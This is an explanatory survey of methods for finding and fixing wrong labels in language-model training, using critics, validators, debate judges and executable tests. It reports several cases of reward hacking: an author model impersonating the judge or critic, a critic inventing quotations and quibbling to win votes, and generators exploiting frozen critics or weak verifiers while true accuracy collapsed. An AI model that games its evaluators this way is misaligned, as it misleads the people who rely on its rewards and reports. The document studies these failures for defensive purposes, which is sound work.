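When annotators disagree about a fact, an outside source may be able to settle it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, built a training method on this idea and tested it on short biographies:

1. A generator writes several biographies of the same person.
2. For each one, a critic picks a sentence and states, in at most eight words, a claim in it that is probably false.
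3. A validator confirms that the sentence makes this claim, then checks the claim against Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the generator earns 1 and the critic 0.

The reward does not use preference labels, so a mistaken annotator cannot cause the critic to be penalised. Step 3 also stops the critic from earning rewards by inventing a false claim and attributing it to the text.

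One biography described the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud. Before training, the critic disputed that she was a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it disputed that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, and explained that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York. The validator tests only whether the disputed claim is false, so the critic could earn the same reward with a wrong explanation.

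The table gives results for eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, tested on 50 people.

| Training method | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Factual precision | Checks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Scalar reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Check every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

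RLAC's main advantage is that it needed less than a fifth of the checks. Its precision here was only slightly higher than that of checking every fact, averaging 83.1% against 79.3% over three runs with a 4-billion-parameter model.

The critic also has to keep learning. When Wu and colleagues froze it, the smaller model reached similar precision (82.5%, against 81.7% with a critic that kept learning), but partly by writing less. It produced 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6.

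Everything depends on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, precision fell to 60.7%, slightly below the 61.9% of the untrained model. A real validator can fail in more systematic ways, because it tests whether a claim matches a source, which is different from whether the claim is true. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, give examples of both kinds of mismatch from a search engine:

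- An answer put the energy in 100 grams of ham sausage at about 212 kilocalories. This was correct, but the retrieved documents did not support it.
- Another answer said that a law on e-commerce makes sellers who fail to deliver pay three to ten times the price. A retrieved document made the same claim, but the law sets no such ratio.

In RLAC, a true statement that Wikipedia omits could fail the check, as in the first example. The generator would lose its reward, and the critic would gain one for disputing the statement. An error that Wikipedia repeats would pass, as in the second example, and a critic that correctly disputed it would earn nothing. Ma and colleagues trained a reward model to judge first whether a sentence matches the documents and then whether it is true. Its F1 score for finding wrong sentences was 0.34, compared with 0.32 for a model trained only on sentence labels, so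 the problem remains largely unsolved.

This kind of check also has a narrow scope. Checking an answer against an encyclopedia cannot show whether it is too long, and errors contributed to only 14% to 24% of the conflicts that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined.

### Having people read the critique beside the output

A person can judge objections that no database covers, and can use a critique to find where to look. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI applied this idea in 2024 when they trained CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques. They worked mostly with code, but their reviewers judged the critiques by reading them, so the method also suits text that cannot be executed.

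Reviewers often could not tell whether a critique was right, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into answers written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors also tried to insert bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing one bug that a good critique should mention.

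Annotators agreed more often about critiques when they had a description of a known bug to compare them with, and critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse. The finished critic caught more inserted bugs than the contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring errors, annotators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

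McAleese and colleagues asked people to review "flawless" answers from ChatGPT training data again when the critic had reported errors in them, with the critique beside each answer. In 24% of cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had faulted, and some reviewers may have believed a persuasive but mistaken critique. Still, they suggest that a developer can find bad labels much faster by first checking the answers that the critic faulted.

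The same method would work for a summary or a biography if someone changed a date or reversed a conclusion. But the label covers only the inserted fault. If the original text already contained a mistake, a critique that finds it but misses the inserted one may get a low rating even though its objection is correct. Reviewers can also reject a correct objection because they lack the knowledge to follow it. Inserted faults also differ from natural ones, so a critic that is good at finding inserted faults may be less good at finding natural ones.

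### Setting a critic against the author

Since 2024, much of the research on critics has used a language model as the judge instead of a person. In debate training, an author proposes a solution, a critic attacks it, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Results have been mixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which training made the author more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In another, debate without training helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

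In their own experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model's judgements supply the reward. The model being trained may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. The researchers tested whether a critic could prevent this on competition-style mathematics problems. These problems have known answers, but in the main experiment the researchers used the answers only to measure the results.

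One Gemini 2.5 Flash model was trained as both author and critic. The judge was a smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It read each solution and critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The author's reward was the share of votes that the answer was right, and the critic's was the share that it was wrong. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
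|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers. More importantly, it kept accuracy near its peak, which is valuable because a developer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall. Without a critic, the judge accepted more and more wrong solutions, so the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of the author's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic.

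The critic's behaviour is less reassuring. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded only for votes against the author. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Some of its objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, while others were quibbles over the wording of the problem. The quibbles seldom won a majority of the votes but sometimes won a few.

A few votes can be enough to teach a model to quibble with correct solutions. Suppose four critiques assess a correct solution. Three concede and earn 0, while the fourth quibbles and wins two of the eight votes, for a reward of 0.25. Under GRPO, the quibble would get an advantage of +1.73 and each concession −0.58. (Kenton and colleagues used a different, proprietary algorithm.) The correct solution would also lose a quarter of its reward.

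Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. This restored the balance, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. When they weakened the judge by limiting how long it could reason, the critic often invented quotations or claimed that the author had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the author reply made the weakened judge more accurate.

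In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the author and trained only the critic, this time using the known answers. When they rewarded the critic for its own correct verdicts, it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or that it changed its verdict too rarely. In either case, a critic can recognise the right verdict and still get little reward for arguing for it.

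Debate therefore depends on a judge instead of a label. In the main experiment, a wrong answer key cannot penalise a sound solution, but a judge can if it fails to follow the solution or accepts a bad objection. The eight votes offer limited protection because they come from one model and are likely to share its errors. The judge and the debaters also belong to the same model family.

The experiment covers only mathematics, where one answer is right. When people reasonably disagree, a judge may still pick a winner. On MultiPref, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a language-model judge picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where annotators disagreed, about as often as in pairs where they agreed on a winner (73.1%). A debate over whether the answer about busy airlines should be short or detailed would probably produce a winner too, and training on that result would penalise an answer that many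 people prefer.

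## What to do when the label, the critique and the test disagree

When an output can be executed, a developer can settle most disputes by running the same independent test on the disputed output and an alternative. The developer can then use the two results to decide whether to change the label, keep it or set the item aside.

### An output labelled correct that the critic faults

Here the alternative is the correction that follows from the critique.

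| Original | Correction | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Credit the critique and relabel the original as wrong |
| Passes | Passes | Keep the label for now and look for an input that separates the two |
| Passes | Fails | Keep the label |
| Fails | Fails | Hold the item out of training and inspect the test |

The airline dispute belongs in the first row. The `> 10` query is also the reference, so the developer should correct it and then regrade every other output for that question.

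If both pass, the test doesn't distinguish the two outputs. This happens when the test database has no airline with exactly ten flights, or when a critic recommends `> 9` in place of a correct `>= 10`. If a thorough search finds no input that separates them, the label stands and the critique was probably mistaken.

Weak tests make the case in this row common. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, a program searched for databases on which a model's rewarded queries and the reference queries return different results. It found such a database for 32.8% of the rewarded queries on average, and the share did not fall as the model improved. One of these queries averaged the prices of single items instead of whole orders, but it earned the reward because each of the customer's orders contained one item.

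If the original answer passes the test and the corrected one fails, the label stands, but the critique may still be sound. Before penalising the critique, the developer should check that the test covers the fault it describes and that the generator changed nothing else.

If the original and the critique's fix both fail, the test may be wrong. For example, the three-airline test would reject both queries if it expected airline codes and they returned names. The developer can check the test by running it on outputs that everyone agrees are correct. If it accepts those, the original is probably wrong, and the critique should get no reward for its fix but only a small penalty. *ReCrit* sets the penalty for this outcome at a tenth of the penalty for breaking a right answer, because a larger one could teach a model to revise answers blindly.

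### A sound output labelled wrong

When the critic approves an output that is labelled wrong, there is no correction to test, so the reference can be tested as the alternative.

| Disputed output | Reference | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Credit the critique, relabel the output as correct and fix the reference |
| Passes | Passes | Look for an input that separates them; if there is none, fix the comparison |
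| Fails | Passes | Keep the label |
| Fails | Fails | Hold the item out and inspect the test |

The second row includes answers such as "0.5" where the reference is "1/2". The label is wrong only because the comparison program failed to match two equivalent answers, and it will probably make the same mistake elsewhere.

*TinyV* handles such cases automatically. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recognise correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. During reinforcement learning, the checker grades every answer first, and the small model checks only the rejected ones. This added 6% to the time per training step. A version that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict worked about as well, but training with it took 54 hours instead of 19.

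| Model and benchmark | Checker alone | Checker and small model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard-to-check answers | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of three ordinary benchmarks | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, hard-to-check answers | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of three ordinary benchmarks | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Most of the gain is on a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from questions on which the checker had rejected a correct answer. They chose the training questions in a similar way, so a developer with ordinary data should expect a smaller gain. The small model also compares answers with the reference, so if the key for the base-3 subtraction lists 1212, the model will probably reject 1202, as the checker does. Since the model can only turn rejections into acceptances, it can't correct false positives and may add some.

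### What a pipeline does to 10,000 labels

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 items are mislabelled, and that each item is labelled either correct or wrong. A critic disputes 80% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. That makes 800 + 450 = 1,250 disputes, of which 64% are justified. An independent test then confirms 90% of the justified disputes and 5% of the others, or about 720 + 22 = 742. Relabelling these 742 items corrects 720 labels and spoils 22, which leaves

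$$1{,}000 - 720 + 22 = 302$$

wrong labels. The error rate falls from 10% to about 3%. The next table compares this with other ways of handling the same disputes.

| Action | Items kept | Wrong labels left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| Relabel every disputed item | 10,000 | 650 | 6.5% |
| Count every disputed item at half weight | 10,000 | 1,000 | 6.4% (weighted) |
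| Relabel only the confirmed disputes | 10,000 | 302 | 3.0% |
| Drop every disputed item | 8,750 | 200 | 2.3% |
| Relabel the confirmed disputes, drop the others | 9,492 | 222 | 2.3% |
| Relabel the confirmed disputes, have a person settle the others | 10,000 | 222 | 2.2% |

Dropping every disputed item gives a lower error rate than testing and relabelling, and it needs no test. But it also discards 450 correctly labelled items, which are probably harder than average, since the critic got them wrong. Xu and colleagues have some evidence that avoiding awkward items lowers performance. With the same checker, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.0% on their hard-to-check benchmark after training on questions with simple answers and 58.6% after training on questions with awkward answers, though the two training sets also differed in other ways.

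The critic never disputed 200 of the 302 remaining errors, so even a perfect test would not have corrected them. The pipeline can correct only the wrong labels that the critic disputes, and that share can be very low. In the project that produced the verified SQL data, experts checked a random sample of BIRD's training set, item by item, after Jin and Zhu's agent had reviewed it. Of the items the agent flagged, 90.6% were faulty, but it had flagged only 24.5% of the faulty items. The agent seemed to miss far fewer in the earlier audit of BIRD Mini-Dev, but nobody had systematically reviewed the examples it passed there. A critic that disputed 24.5% of the 1,000 wrong labels would leave at least 755 of them in place.

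The test also limits the harm from a critic that has learned the labels' mistakes. If such a critic disputes the 200 correct labels in the earlier example of 500 boundary-phrase items, a test that confirms 5% of unjustified disputes would let through only ten of them. The 300 wrong labels would remain because the critic would not dispute them.

### Relabel, drop, reduce the weight or ask a person

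Many developers have no test and must act on the flag alone. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared dropping flagged preference pairs with reversing their labels. Their best method flagged a pair if more than half of six public reward models preferred the rejected answer. They then trained Llama3-8B on the cleaned data and had a separate reward model score its answers.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs dropped | Flagged pairs reversed |
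|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Dropping flagged pairs scored higher than reversing their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons, which covered five ways of flagging pairs and four datasets. Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs to find out why. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, so neither answer was worth learning from. Some of the flagged labels were already right. They had no verified labels to measure against, so the results of those 20 comparisons depend on the reward model that did the scoring.

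Relabelling has worked better in mathematics. Yang and colleagues tested several remedies on data where half the labels were wrong and matched the model's own mistakes. Their relabelling method reached 41.9% accuracy, compared with 35.5% for plain GRPO. Penalising overconfident outputs gave 36.6%, softening the labels 35.1% and training on a random selection of items 34.8%. Their method had some evidence for a specific replacement answer, whereas a flag on a preference pair may indicate only that something is wrong with the pair. Developers should relabel an item when they have evidence for the new label and drop it when they only have evidence against the old one.

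*DE-Venus* (2026) builds this into a later version of the relabelling method. The model's top answer replaces the label only if it passes fixed reliability thresholds and beats the current label's record by a set margin. The evidence still comes from the model's own answers, so the method won't correct a mistake that the model shares with the annotator.

Reducing the weight suits a check that is informative but unreliable. In the verified-SQL work, a query that matches the reference query's results earns 0.8 instead of 1 if the search finds a database on which the two return different results. The reduction is small because the search tool can fail. However, GRPO's normalisation can cancel the effect of keeping it small. If four queries all match the reference's results and the search refutes three of them, the rewards are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. The three refuted queries each get an advantage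 of −0.58, the same as if they had earned 0. Developers also have to correct the references before using the search, because it compares each query with the reference.

Human review is the most expensive option, and one reviewer is not enough. For the verified SQL data, one expert examined each item before reading the agent's report, then drafted a correction. A second expert repeated the investigation, and 16.2% of the first drafts failed this review. Some items took four rounds. The team dropped 1.5% of items because the question could not be answered from the database.

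The team also ran each corrected query and sent it back for another look if its result matched the original's. This catches pointless changes, but would also send back a correct change from `> 10` to `>= 10` if no airline had exactly ten flights. The same mistake occurs in BIRD as well as Spider. One BIRD question asks for "at least 200 movies", but the notes supplied with it had "> 200".

### What verified labels are worth

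This work produced a set of about 2,500 verified items. Errors had affected 61% of the sample. The paper trained Kimi-K2.6 on the verified set and on BIRD's original training set, which is 3.8 times as large. It tested the models on two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev, one with only the reference queries corrected and one with the questions and notes corrected too. The accuracies below are calculated from the final scores and differences the paper reports. "Extra reward terms" means the 0.8 rule and a penalty for not working through the notes.

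| Training | References corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Original labels, with extra reward terms | 74.4% | 80.0% |
| Verified labels | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Verified labels, with extra reward terms | 91.4% | 93.8% |

Training on the original labels made a strong model worse than it was before. The paper traces some of this decline to specific annotation errors. BIRD's annotators often left out the keyword `DISTINCT`, and a model trained on their queries used it correctly in only 5 of 30 problems that needed it.

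Some of the same researchers helped to correct the test sets, so part of the gain may come from learning their conventions, such as how to handle ties. That can't explain all of it, because a second model, Qwen3-235B, scored 11.0 to 16.1 points higher with verified labels than with the original ones, including gains of 11.8 and 14.0 points on two versions of Spider 2.0, a separate benchmark. For text-to-SQL, this is strong evidence that a small verified set can be more useful than a large unverified one. In mathematics, Zhu and Kang also found that clean data gave better results than noisy data, and none of the five improved algorithms they tried made up the difference.

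### Trusting a critic only where it agrees with the tests

Some methods settle disagreements automatically during training. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, trained a model that writes code together with a critic that predicts whether each program will pass its tests. The critic's scores add detail to the pass-or-fail reward, but only to the extent that they agree with the tests. For program $i$ in a group, the advantage is

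$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \alpha\,\rho\,S_i$$

where $A_i$ is the usual GRPO advantage from the test results and $S_i$ is the critic's score, normalised in the same way. The weight α is 0.5. The factor ρ is the rank correlation, within the group, between the critic's scores and the test results. It is 1 when they agree fully, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed.

With the system, Qwen3-8B averaged 48.3% accuracy on six programming benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 repository repairs, accuracy rose from 14.6% to 18.3%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 1.9 to 5.5 points. The system needed 10.7 test runs per completed repair instead of 18.6, because the critic chose which programs to run. Part of the improvement comes from using the critic after training to guide new attempts. With only one round of attempts,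 the average on the six benchmarks was 46.9%.

The factor ρ matters more than the critic's scores alone. Without the critic's term in training, the average was 45.2%. Adding the term with ρ fixed at 1, which always gave the critic's scores full weight, raised the average to 46.0%. Letting ρ vary raised it further, to 48.3%.

In the airline case, the model writes one `>= 10` query and three `> 10` queries. The critic gives one score to the query it considers right and a different score to the other three.

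| Tests | Critic | ρ | Advantage of `>= 10`, tests only | Advantage of `>= 10`, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | +1.73 | +2.60 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 | +1.73 | +2.60 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 | −1.73 | −2.60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | −1.73 | −2.60 |

The second row shows how the method protects against a bad critic. Because ρ is negative, the formula reverses the critic's scores, and the correct query still gains. In the third row, the tests come from the faulty reference and the critic is right. The formula reverses the critic's scores here too, so the correct query receives a penalty 50% larger than it would with no critic. When the disagreement is weaker, ρ is near zero and the critic's scores have almost no effect.

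A sound critic can't help in the other difficult case either. If no airline has exactly ten flights, all four queries pass the test. Because the four results are identical, their correlation with the critic's scores is undefined. It is usually set to zero, which removes the critic's term even though only the critic's scores distinguish the queries.

The critic also learns from the test results, so if the tests are wrong in a consistent way, it will learn to reproduce their errors. Its correlation with the test results rose from 0.18 to 0.71 during training. Cao and He take this as a sign that it was learning correctness, which is reasonable if the tests are sound. If the tests are faulty, the same rise could mean that it was learning their errors.

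*ExecuCritic* is therefore a good choice for a developer who has already audited the tests. A developer who hasn't can use the problems with a strongly negative ρ as a list of what to check, particularly early in training, before the critic has learned to agree.

### Warning signs during training

Rising reward doesn't show that training is going well. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a developer can't in general use the training record to detect wrong outputs that the verifier accepted. Even a complete record of prompts, outputs and verdicts would look the same whether every accepted output was right or some were wrong.

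In another experiment, a small model was trained to replace digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and the others wrong. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of outputs, but only 2.2% were correct.

Moya and colleagues then added audits that revealed whether an accepted output was correct. Their method pushes the model away from the errors the audits find, and removes any part of that push that would change the overall acceptance rate. With that rate unchanged, fewer accepted errors mean more correct outputs. Auditing every accepted output raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter gave 95.2%. The theory assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct output and that the audits are right.

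A developer should therefore keep a set of audited items out of training and watch for three signs.

When agreement with 200 audited items is 90%, the 95% interval is about four points either way, so a drop to 80% is unlikely to be chance. With 50 items, the interval is about eight points either way.

The set should include recent outputs, because a critic can remain accurate on old ones while the model learns to exploit it. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes a generator trained on a frozen critic's scores. The average score rose from about 3 to over 80, while the true success rate on the same problems fell from 78% to zero. Using a better frozen critic had the same result. The remedy was to keep training the critic on the generator's latest outputs, with extra training whenever it ranked a success above a failure less than 90% of the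 time.

Agreement on recent outputs can also fall because the task has become harder. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trained a critic to tell a model's answers from an expert's. As the model approached the expert's level, the critic could only guess, and training became unstable. Showing the critic both answers and letting it call a tie helped. Keeping some older audited items in the set makes it possible to tell a harder task from a change in the critic, since agreement on those items should hold steady if the critic has not changed.

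Overall agreement with the labels can hide a critic that approves or rejects nearly everything. If 90% of the audited outputs are correct, a critic that approves all of them agrees with 90% of the labels. The developer should measure agreement separately for right and wrong outputs to catch the problem early, because a critic that always gives the same verdict, like the one at Nebius, gets no training signal from GRPO.

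**Disputes may be concentrated in one kind of problem.** Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 wrong labels in the 10,000-item pipeline belong to the 500 boundary-phrase items. The critic would dispute about 250 of those 500, so 5% of the items would produce 20% of the disputes. Xu and colleagues found a similar cluster in their mathematics data. More than half of the answers that the checker rejected for problems from one collection of Chinese school exercises were correct.

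A cluster of disputes can also mean that the critic misunderstands that kind of problem. Testing about twenty of the disputes usually shows whether the critic or the labels are wrong. If most of the results support the critic, the developer should check every label for that kind of problem, including those the critic accepted.
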